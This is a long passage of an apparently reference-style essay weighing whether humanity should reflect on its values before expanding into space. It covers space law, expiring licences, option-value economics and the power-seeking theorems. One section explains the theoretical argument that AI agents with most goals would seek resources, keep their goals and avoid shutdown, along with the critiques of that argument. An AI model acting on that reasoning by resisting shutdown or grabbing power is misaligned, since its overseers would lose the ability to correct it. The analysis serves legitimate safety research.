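The philosopher Chelsea Haramia, in *Why We Need Space Ethicists*, gives a further reason for letting science go first. If settlers bring microbes to Mars, scientists who later find life there may be unable to tell whether it is Martian. Humanity could have both the discoveries and the new societies if research came first, but settling first might lose the discoveries for good. Haramia concludes that science should go first whenever that is the only order that allows both projects, because preventing a valuable project is worse than delaying one.

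By the same reasoning, if people can reflect and then expand, but can't usefully reflect after expanding, they should reflect first. The principle does not help where delay would itself destroy something. Haramia acknowledges that sometimes doing either of two projects first rules out the other, and people then have to choose between them.

Schwartz and Haramia would delay a town on Mars that Caleb's argument would allow. MacAskill is more concerned about who controls the energy and materials of the solar system. The Sun gives out roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured a large part of it could outgrow all the others and dominate them without a war. He might therefore consider an industrial project with no settlers and no microbes the most dangerous kind, even if it seemed harmless to the other three.

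Others oppose space settlement altogether. According to Boston Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues emphatically in *Dark Skies* that colonising space is undesirable. His view is a conclusion about what humanity should ultimately do, and a society that reflects first could still reject it.

### Limits while people reflect

*How to make the future better* sets out several ways to keep the choice open. The simplest is to delay large-scale extraction and settlement. Governments could ban the ownership or use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require many countries to approve each claim. They could also rely on informal norms. MacAskill gives the example of a rule that, for this century, would prevent any single country or company from using most of the Sun's output or claiming most of the accessible stars and galaxies.

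Other limits would apply only after some event. Governments could agree today that restrictions will begin once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, or once AI systems begin to improve AI at an explosive rate. Such an agreement would not restrict today's satellite companies. Governments might also accept it more readily, because few expect the event to happen soon.

Ord suggested a limit on travel beyond the solar system. Any new space law or treaty could include a clause that makes such travel, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement, or that allows only missions inspectors have verified as scientific. MacAskill thinks the clause might meet little resistance, since hardly anyone now has plans for other stars. It would restrict the first step of expansion, reaching, and would not depend on anyone being able to take resources back later.

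MacAskill does not expect governments to choose a long delay. He thinks people in space policy ignore rapid expansion because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years, and that settlement may start only a few years after they realise otherwise. He thinks "finders keepers" is reasonably likely to become the rule if there is no agreement. 80,000 Hours is also doubtful about delay, because it may require more cooperation than rival countries and companies can achieve. It suggests countries may agree more easily about the very distant future, because they care less about their own advantage that far ahead.

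### What space law now allows

Present law contains few such limits. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves every state free to explore and use space, but forbids states to appropriate any part of it. It makes states responsible for their companies' activities and requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds, which might rule out seeding a planet with microbes. It contains no explicit rule on whether a company owns the metal it mines from an asteroid, and no limit on how much a company may take.

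In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens and companies own, transport, use and sell the resources they extract from the Moon, asteroids and other bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws with similar aims. Supporters compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a crew may own its catch without owning the ocean. The comparison is less reassuring if a company can dismantle a whole asteroid, because the company could then take all of the asteroid's material without ever owning the asteroid itself.

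The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, support the same reading of the treaty. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and they can set up safety zones around their operations. NASA welcomed Botswana as the 68th signatory on 25 June (NASA, 2026) and Vietnam as the 78th on 28 October. China and Russia have a rival lunar programme with its own rules.

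A group within the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to write principles that all sides can accept. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the group published a consolidated draft in September 2026 and planned six meetings before April 2027. The group hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to *Outer Space* (United Nations, 2026), a record of the committee's legal discussions.

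The principles would not restrain a determined country. An earlier draft of the preamble from the committee, COPUOS, states that they create no legally binding rights or obligations. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) records that, in October 2025, members had also not yet agreed on whether to include a statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation.

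A company can therefore reach an asteroid and build on it with its government's permission, and under American law it can own whatever it extracts. No international rule requires the rest of the world to agree before someone launches a probe to another star.

Governments have tried an if-then rule before. The Moon Agreement of 1979 covers the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system except Earth. Its parties promised to set up an international regime for mining once mining was about to become feasible. Even though that point was still distant, the main space powers never joined, so the promise doesn't bind the countries most likely to start mining.

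### Intelsat and the 19-year rule

Restrictions strong enough to keep everyone at home could themselves be hard to undo. The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection records a similar criticism, that making humanity secure enough to reflect would require irreversible decisions about space and world government, which the reflection was supposed to postpone. To address this kind of problem, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless governments renew them. Expiry dates matter more because advanced AI might be able to enforce a law indefinitely.

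*How to make the future better* quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson took the number from mortality tables, which implied that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. An older law would rest on the consent of a majority who had since died. MacAskill notes that the argument would fail for people who never died, though he thinks that over long enough periods we should treat someone's later self as a different person.

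Madison replied that regular expiry would encourage factions and weaken respect for government. He also feared violent struggles over property as the laws protecting it neared expiry. The same could happen in space, where the property might be whole planets. MacAskill concedes that countries might spend huge amounts competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal.

His example of success is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964 and five years later started negotiating definitive ones, which came into force in 1973. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. The United States initially held a majority of the votes, which it gave up under the definitive agreements.

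Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes give up an early advantage, but the United States had good reason to cooperate. A global communications network needs ground stations and customers in other countries, so the United States could not just take the satellites and leave. The owner of a self-sufficient industry in space might not need partners in the same way.

### Whether permissions would expire in time

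Expiring licences protect a civilisation that is undecided about its values better than expiring bans do, provided that somebody can make the licence holder stop. Once a ban on mining asteroids expires, everyone may mine them, so a country that wants to mine only has to block the ban's renewal. The holder of an expiring mining licence, by contrast, must stop unless others agree to extend it.

Fast growth could make that impossible. Suppose a company receives a 20-year licence when its space operations are worth 1 per cent of Earth's economy, and these operations double in value every two years while Earth's economy does not grow. They overtake Earth's economy after about 13 years and are worth about ten times as much when the licence expires. If they instead double every six months, MacAskill's example of highly destabilising growth, they overtake it in just over three years.

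A licence could instead expire after a certain amount of growth. If the company had to seek renewal when its operations reached 2 per cent of Earth's economy, the rest of the world would still be fifty times as rich as the company. MacAskill similarly suggests that a law might end after a given amount of computation instead of a given number of years. Rapid growth would require frequent reviews, however, and governments might struggle to negotiate one every six months.

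Other countries could enforce the expiry of a Mars base's licence by withholding supplies, as long as the base needed them. The base's owners would therefore have a reason to make it self-sufficient before the licence ran out. To prevent this, governments would need to limit the base's independence as well as its growth, although independence is what would make it useful for human survival.

Rivals would at least find it hard to hide a large industry in space. MacAskill argues that governments have more ways to regulate visible physical growth than improvements in software, and that they could build trust in small steps. The United States might promise to limit how much power generation it adds each year, and China might do the same after seeing the promise kept. Either could later abandon the arrangement, but the other would probably notice in time to respond. Even the Outer Space Treaty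 lets any party withdraw on a year's notice, so the other parties would need to be able to respond within that year.

None of this would work for a ship that was already far away. An order to stop would take 50 years to reach a ship 50 light years away, and the settlers could ignore it. Engineers could build an uncrewed probe that shuts down unless it receives a signal renewing its permission, but other countries would have to inspect it before launch and trust that nobody could disable the mechanism or forge the signal. An expiring licence can restrain an industry that still depends on Earth, but for travel to other stars, governments would have to reach agreement before departure, as Ord's clause requires.

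## What the theorems on power-seeking say about keeping options open

The case for expanding first starts from the premise that resources are useful for almost any values. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument about artificial agents in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. They thought that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paperclips would each do better if it survived, kept its present goals, became more intelligent and had more resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things, whatever their final goals. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

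The inference has a gap, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a billion dollars, which would help with many plans but is worth less to Gallow than the time it would take to earn. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

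Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced the informal argument with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. These theorems are the most precise support available for the idea that an agent should gain power before its goals are known, but they also show where that idea fails.

### Markov decision processes

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent that makes one choice after another. Such a model has four parts:

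- States are the situations the agent can be in, such as "on Earth, with no probes launched".
- Actions are the choices the agent has in each state.
- Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each of the others. They depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.
- A reward function, *R*, gives each state a number for how good it is according to the agent's goal.

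A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ times its value, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A reward ten steps ahead counts for about nine tenths of its value if γ is 0.99, but only about a thousandth if γ is 0.5.

A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. It is optimal if no other policy yields a higher total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed, let the reward function vary, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

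### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it with a quantity called POWER:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*ₘₐₓ(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state and *R*(*s*) is the reward of that state. *V*ₘₐₓ(*s*, γ) is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect from *s* onwards if *R* were its goal. E is an average over the agent's possible goals, weighted by their probability. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

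The formula simplifies when the agent's next move takes it to a final state, where it stays forever. If the final state has reward *r*, the agent collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + γ³*r* + …, which sums to γ*r*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *r*. POWER is then the highest reward among the final states the agent can reach, averaged over the possible goals.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a junction where the only exit is to final state A. The right path leads to a junction with exits to final states B, C and D. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At the left junction the agent can only go to A, so its POWER is 0.5, the average reward of a single state. At the right junction it can pick the best of three states, so its POWER is 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards.

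The formula finds the value of the best path for each possible goal and then averages those values, so it applies only if the agent knows its goal by the time it has to choose. An agent that had to pick among B, C and D without knowing its goal would average 0.5, no better than at the left junction. The extra 0.25 is option value in the ordinary sense, and an agent gets it only if it learns its goal. Applying the formula to a civilisation therefore means assuming that reflection will happen and that people will act on its conclusions.

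### The symmetry argument

A very patient agent at the fork cares almost entirely about where it ends up. The four final states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best in three cases out of four. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next state, and is equally likely to prefer either junction.

Turner and colleagues' main argument relies on swapping rewards and does not require them to be random. Suppose the rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A patient agent goes left, to A. If A and B swap rewards, the agent goes right. This swap turns every arrangement that favours the left path into one that favours the right, and never turns two arrangements into the same one, so at least as many arrangements favour the right as the left. A can also swap with C or D, which gives three arrangements favouring the right for every one favouring the left.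 Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards, 6 favour the left and 18 the right.

The general theorem applies when one branch contains a copy of another, meaning that anything the agent could do on the smaller branch has a counterpart on the larger one after some states swap labels. In that case, most reward functions favour the larger branch, in the sense that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues conclude that keeping options open tends to be optimal.

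They also prove a version for extremely patient agents that depends only on where an agent can end up. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score. Since being switched off is often a dead end too, Turner and colleagues expect most goals to give an agent a reason to avoid it.

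A path can have high POWER even though most goals do better elsewhere, because POWER is an average and a very large benefit to a few goals can raise it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. In an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner also conceded that one link he had shown between power and convergence was partly tautological, because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

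### What random goals favour

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. If the agent has only one decision to make, between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act would gain it resources or save its life, because the agent might have desires that count against gaining resources or surviving.

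Gallow finds that when an agent with randomly chosen desires faces more choices, it leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, offered one a day, and each day the agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it wants the first is only one in ten, so it will probably wait.

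This tendency differs from a tendency to survive or to gather resources. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that compares complete plans in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because far more of the plans begin with playing. Expansion might similarly open up many later decisions while reducing the chance that anyone survives to make them.

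Gallow also lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome. People might prefer a galaxy they left alone while they reflected over an identical one they seized before reflecting. If so, the two count as different outcomes, and a civilisation that seizes the galaxy before reflecting can no longer reach the one in which it left the galaxy alone.

### Counting options that hardly differ

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a problem about counting. In Thorstad's example, engineers replace an agent's "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

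Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two replies, each with a problem. They can accept the result, but then engineers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. But then the agent's choice depends on how it values the states, not on how many there are, so the fact that "off" is a single state no longer shows that the agent would avoid it.

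The problem is just as serious for a civilisation. Expanding from one planet to a galaxy would give people vastly more ways to arrange matter, but the extra choice is worth very little if they would value nearly all the arrangements equally. Defenders of expanding first need to show that it provides options that differ in value according to the moral views people might come to hold.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Giving him the options of blackmail and murder would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it would hardly make him more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others because designers try to specify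 good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to find arrangements that do not encourage seeking power.

This objection applies less to a civilisation that has not settled its values than to Thorstad. Such a civilisation will eventually act on a view it cannot yet identify, so it has good reason to consider how it would fare under many views. But it should weight those views by their probability instead of counting every rearrangement equally. Reflection is very unlikely to conclude that filling a galaxy with torment is the best possible use of it, so an agreement ruling this out would remove almost no option value. Losing an option that many plausible views rank highly would remove far more.

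Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing something from pursuing it regardless of the harm to other things one values. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, a civilisation may have some reason to acquire resources but not enough to acquire whole galaxies before it has reflected on its values.

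In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also questions whether such simple models can describe agents intelligent enough to be dangerous. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) answers part of this objection by extending the results beyond perfectly optimal agents to many decision procedures that are easy to retarget, meaning that a change of settings is enough to direct them at a different goal. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether anyone could redirect a civilisation spread over many star systems so easily.

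### A theorem about resources

Turner and colleagues prove results about options, but they only conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly, and Thorstad's 2024 paper examines it in detail.

In this model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent decides how many resources to put into each region and what to do there. The value it assigns to the universe is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will strip it of resources whenever it can use them to do better elsewhere. If the agent does care, but the difference between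 the best and worst states of the region is worth at most *c*, it will still strip the region if using those resources elsewhere gains it more than *c*.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising, noting that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Still, the model supports expanding first more directly than the option theorems do. Most people today probably care little about what happens in an uninhabited star system, so taking its energy would seem to give them more resources with little loss of anything they value.

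But a civilisation that has not settled its values does not know *c*. It might conclude that untouched planets are valuable, or that microbes living on them matter. The model also puts everything the agent gathers into a common pool, which the agent can spend in any region at the next step. A civilisation could use energy gathered near the Sun in roughly this way, but it would have much more trouble using the output of a star a thousand light years away.

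### Tarsney's newer theorems

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves more general results that answer some of the critics. Tarsney describes an agent's position by all the lotteries the agent could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

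The result is stronger when the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Almost every agent that cares about outcomes at all will then prefer the larger set, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Money, energy or computing power might extend an agent's choices in this way, though Tarsney admits that this idealises them considerably. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set contains the other.

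Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goal | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
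|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers to improve its chance of the one good outcome. Both kinds of people take part in the dispute about expansion. Some, like Caleb, want above all to prevent vast suffering, so they want the power to exclude the worst futures. Others think that most futures would achieve only a small part of what is possible, so they want the power to bring about the best ones. The two groups can disagree about which policy keeps the more important options open, and no neutral measure of power will settle that disagreement.

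Tarsney expects the theorems to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless seeking it had serious downsides or the alternative was already very good. The theorems predict much less in a world of many powerful parties, where none has a good chance of such power. This matters for MacAskill's worry that one country might capture a large part of the Sun's output. That opportunity could tempt governments with almost any values, including those that would be content with a modest share if total control were impossible.

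### Whether a civilisation fits the assumptions

The theorems assume a single agent that chooses every action, but a civilisation consists of people and governments who want different things. Expanding at the fork might lead to the junction with exits to B, C and D, but with three owners sharing control of it, each determined to take a different exit. The outcome then depends on which owner wins the struggle. All three final states are physically possible, but the civilisation can no longer pick the best of them. On average it gets 0.5, the same as if A had been its only choice.

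Another assumption is that the agent's goals stay the same whatever it does. Tarsney states this explicitly, and Gallow shows why an agent would want it. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose freely between *a* and *b*, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, and *a* with its new desires. If each is equally likely to be the one the agent now likes best, it will prefer to keep its desires in two cases out of three.

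A civilisation that wants to reflect hopes that good arguments will change its values, but it does not want wealth, isolation or life in a settlement to change them for other reasons. The theorems do not distinguish between these two kinds of change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, a civilisation could act rationally at every step and still drift away from its original aims.

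Whether expansion keeps options open depends on whose options are at stake. In a Markov decision process, the same agent goes on choosing in whatever state it reaches. Robots that wait near a distant star for instructions fit this assumption fairly well. Settlers who ignore instructions don't fit it, because once they control a star system, the people who sent them have nothing left to choose there. For the senders, the system is then like Pac-Man's "game over" state, however many choices the settlers have.

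The last assumption is that nobody reacts to the agent's plans. Transition probabilities are fixed, so the model can include a rival only as part of the environment, behaving the same way whatever the agent is planning. Real rivals would respond to an attempt to claim the stars, and might start a wasteful race like the one in Dai's model of competition for a galaxy. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

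Tarsney illustrates the question with friends ordering a pizza. If they would all accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings and nobody loses anything. If they want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power at least partly reduces another's. Rivals also make waiting riskier, and the theorems don't help determine which effect is larger.

Later control may be the easiest of the four assumptions to meet, at least with uncrewed probes. The other three describe a united civilisation with no rivals, whose values change only through reflection, and such a civilisation would also find it easy to wait.

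### Reachable outcomes rather than resources

In the option theorems, optimal policies tend to take actions that leave more outcomes within reach. Resources matter only as a means to this. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because the robot cannot put it back together and so would lose options. Seeding a planet with microbes also permanently removes options, even if it extends a civilisation's reach to another star.

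The four final states from the fork can also represent a civilisation's choices. A is a future in which people leave the distant stars alone, and B, C and D are three ways to use them. The rewards are random and independent, as before.

| Choice now | Final states still within reach | Chance that the best of the four is among them | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand and commit to one use | B | 25% | 0.50 |
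| Expand, with all three uses open | B, C, D | 75% | 0.75 |
| Wait, if waiting loses nothing | A, B, C, D | 100% | 0.80 |

Waiting ranks first because a civilisation that waits can still expand, while one that has expanded may be unable to undo it. Expanding and committing to one use ranks last, even though it involves as many resources as expanding with all three uses open. The symmetry argument for preferring three open uses to one is also an argument against any expansion that leaves only one.

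If a civilisation could easily undo its expansion, it would matter little whether it expanded or reflected first. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.999, the difference is at most 0.001. A patient civilisation that could easily expand and withdraw would therefore have almost as much POWER before expanding as after. Acquiring resources early adds options only to the extent that acquiring them later would be impossible or would bring in less.

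Turner's thesis describes a game that comes closer to the policy of deciding later. A human gives an AI its objective only after a delay, and until then the AI does best to maximise its expected performance over all the objectives it might receive. It therefore has reason to gather things that would be useful for most of those objectives and to avoid damage that would hamper many of them. For example, if a factory robot spills paint, every objective that requires a clean floor becomes harder to achieve. This supports a civilisation acquiring resources that could serve many values, as long as it does nothing in the process that it might later need to undo.

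Turner's own method for making AI systems cautious is stricter. It penalises an AI for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks, even tasks chosen at random. Taken literally, the rule would discourage a civilisation from greatly increasing its abilities before settling its values, as well as from losing abilities it already has.

The table leaves out whatever a civilisation loses by waiting. If waiting made D impossible, A, B and C would remain, and POWER would be 0.75, the same as for expanding with all three uses open. Waiting and expanding would then tie under the theorems, because swapping the labels of A and D turns one set of outcomes into the other. Only a judgement about whether A or D is more likely to be the better future could break the tie. In practice, waiting would probably make every use of the stars slightly smaller instead of ruling one out. The civilisation would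 then have to weigh a wider choice against more resources, and Tarsney's theorems do not rank those two positions.

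## Comparing the loss from waiting with the loss from committing

Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should see great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future accordingly. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, but waiting may permanently lose resources, and expanding may permanently commit them to the wrong use. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving land, factories and pollution.

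### Irreversible development

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, gave economists the idea that anyone who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now, which is permanent, or preserve it and choose again later, after learning what each use will be worth.

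Suppose the land will be worth 60 in the later period if developed, and either 0 or 100, with equal chances, if preserved. On average development looks better, by 60 to 50. But an owner who waits will keep the land wild if that turns out to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which yields 80 on average. An owner who compares only the averages therefore undervalues waiting by 20. Economists call this amount the quasi-option value. If *D* is the later value of developed land and *P* the later value of preserved land, it is

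E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the average result of choosing now. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. The owner should still develop now if doing so would bring in over 20 more than preservation during the first period.

The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the delay allows people to learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits moral reflection fairly well, since people can argue about what is valuable without settling another star, but it fits less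 well if some of the evidence about good ways to live could come only from settlements.

The same reasoning applies whether people are unsure of the facts or of what they will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives a value for conserving things such as biodiversity from uncertainty about future preferences, and finds that this value can be a powerful reason to conserve them. Discovering a moral error is more than a change in tastes, but a civilisation benefits from still having the choice in either case.

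The result is less certain to hold when the owner can choose how much to develop, not just whether to develop. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. It holds if information is worth more to people with more flexibility.

### The option to wait and the option to grow

Companies face a similar choice when they decide when to build a factory. Suppose a factory costs £1,000, lasts for ever and makes one item a year, which sells for £100 this year. From next year the price will be £150 or £50 for good, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now brings in £100 this year and an average of £100 a year afterwards, which is worth £1,100 today and leaves a profit of £100. If the company waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, and will then make a profit of £650. The chance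 of that is one half, so waiting is worth £325 on average next year, or about £295 today. The company should wait even though building now would be profitable.

Fisher proves that the value of postponing the factory has the same mathematical form as the quasi-option value of land. The value of postponing can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found that, under reasonable assumptions, a company may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

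All this assumes that the company can still build next year for the same price. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, note that most models assume both that a company can never undo an investment and that it can wait at no cost, so they cannot show which assumption matters. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, separate the two assumptions. In their model, a company buys machinery now and can later sell some at a lower price or buy more at a higher one. Being able to buy more later is a reason to hold back now, and being able to sell later is a reason to buy now. The option to wait therefore comes from being able to expand later, while irreversibility only removes the option to sell. When a company has both options, their combined effect could favour either buying now or waiting.

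A civilisation deciding when to expand needs to know two quantities. The waiting loss, *L*, is the share of obtainable resources it would lose by reflecting before expanding. A high *L* is like a steep rise in the price of machinery, which Abel and colleagues say may result from limited land, scarce permits or the arrival of rivals. The fixed share, *f*, is the share of resources acquired early whose use becomes fixed before reflection ends. A high *f* is like a low resale price for the machinery.

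Abel and colleagues also explain why some purchases are harder to reverse than others. A steel company will want to sell a mill when demand for steel is low, but that is when no other steel company will pay much for it. It can sell its office furniture more easily because businesses of every kind use desks. A civilisation that expands early would similarly want convertible resources, which it can still use for goals it chooses later. Stored energy is probably easier to redirect to new goals than a world full of settlers.

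Investing early can also create opportunities. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998), in *Strategic Growth Options*, study a company whose early investment helps it take advantage of later growth. Rivals may then stay out of the market or cede market share to it. If the advantage is strong, greater uncertainty encourages the company to invest early, because it will gain a great deal if the market booms. Lin and Kulatilaka (2007), in *Strategic Growth Options in Network Industries*, find a similar effect when early investment persuades people to adopt a technical standard. When uncertainty is high, this option to grow is often worth more than the option to wait. But uncertainty also makes waiting more valuable, and Perotti and Kulatilaka, in *Time-to-Market Capability as a Stackelberg Growth Option*, conclude that its overall effect is often ambiguous.

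A country that built the first large industry in space might discourage its rivals in the same way. But these models measure the gains to a single company, and some of those gains come at its rivals' expense. Humanity would benefit from one country's early lead only if that country used the resources better than the others would have, or if the lead prevented a wasteful race.

### Permanent losses on both sides in climate policy

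Climate policy is the best-studied case in which both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. If warming turns out to be mild, money spent on cleaner power stations is hard to recover. If warming turns out to be severe, people can't quickly undo the damage, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time. Postponing expansion is like cutting emissions in that people would accept a permanent loss to prevent irreversible damage.

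Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a hypothetical example. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and ending the emissions permanently would cost $2 billion. Each ton does $20 of damage a year while it remains in the environment, and 2 per cent of the stock disappears each year. In ten years, people will learn whether the annual damage per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on. On average, ending emissions now would prevent $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours acting now.

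That comparison leaves out the option of waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is $30. Acting now instead of waiting costs an extra $1.330 billion on average, because society pays sooner and may pay for something it did not need. It also prevents an extra $1.243 billion of damage. Waiting is therefore slightly better, but small changes to the example reverse the answer.

| Version of the example | Extra cost of acting now ($bn) | Extra damage prevented ($bn) | Better choice |
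|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Damage turns out to be $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Society can reverse the policy and recover 90% of its cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

The third version has the same average damage as the original but more uncertainty, which strengthens the case for waiting considerably. Under the original policy of waiting, society acts if the damage is high. Waiting lets society avoid an expense it would regret if the damage were low, and would regret most if there were no damage.

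In a later review, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) found that studies of global warming reached different conclusions for similar reasons. Those that left out catastrophes tended to support acting slowly. In one, by the economist Charles Kolstad, greenhouse gases built up so gradually that people could always correct an early mistake by emitting slightly less later. Studies that included a possible catastrophe could support early and stringent cuts, especially if nobody knew how much warming would trigger it. Pindyck concluded that the combined effect of the two kinds of irreversibility "tends to be model-specific". The science and the models have changed since 2006, and some recent models support rapid cuts.

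In Clarke and Reed's model, which the review covers, a catastrophe may strike at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero. People should pollute more now if the chance of catastrophe is the same however much they pollute, since restraint will not save them, but less if the chance rises steeply with pollution. Similarly, the danger that somebody will lock in humanity's values is a reason against expansion only to the extent that expansion increases that danger. If a world government would lock them in on Earth anyway, giving up expansion into space would not prevent it.

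### A break-even model

The following model, which is this reference's own, illustrates how large the fixed share can be before expanding first becomes worse than reflecting first. Its numbers are not estimates.

A civilisation can put its resources to any of four uses. Putting all the resources into any one use yields a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Only reflection reveals these values. A civilisation that chooses before reflecting can do no better than pick at random, which yields 0.5 on average. One that reflects first picks the best of the four, which yields 0.8 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.3.

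If the civilisation expands first, a share *f* of its resources goes to a use that nobody has examined and the remainder goes to the best use. The average value is

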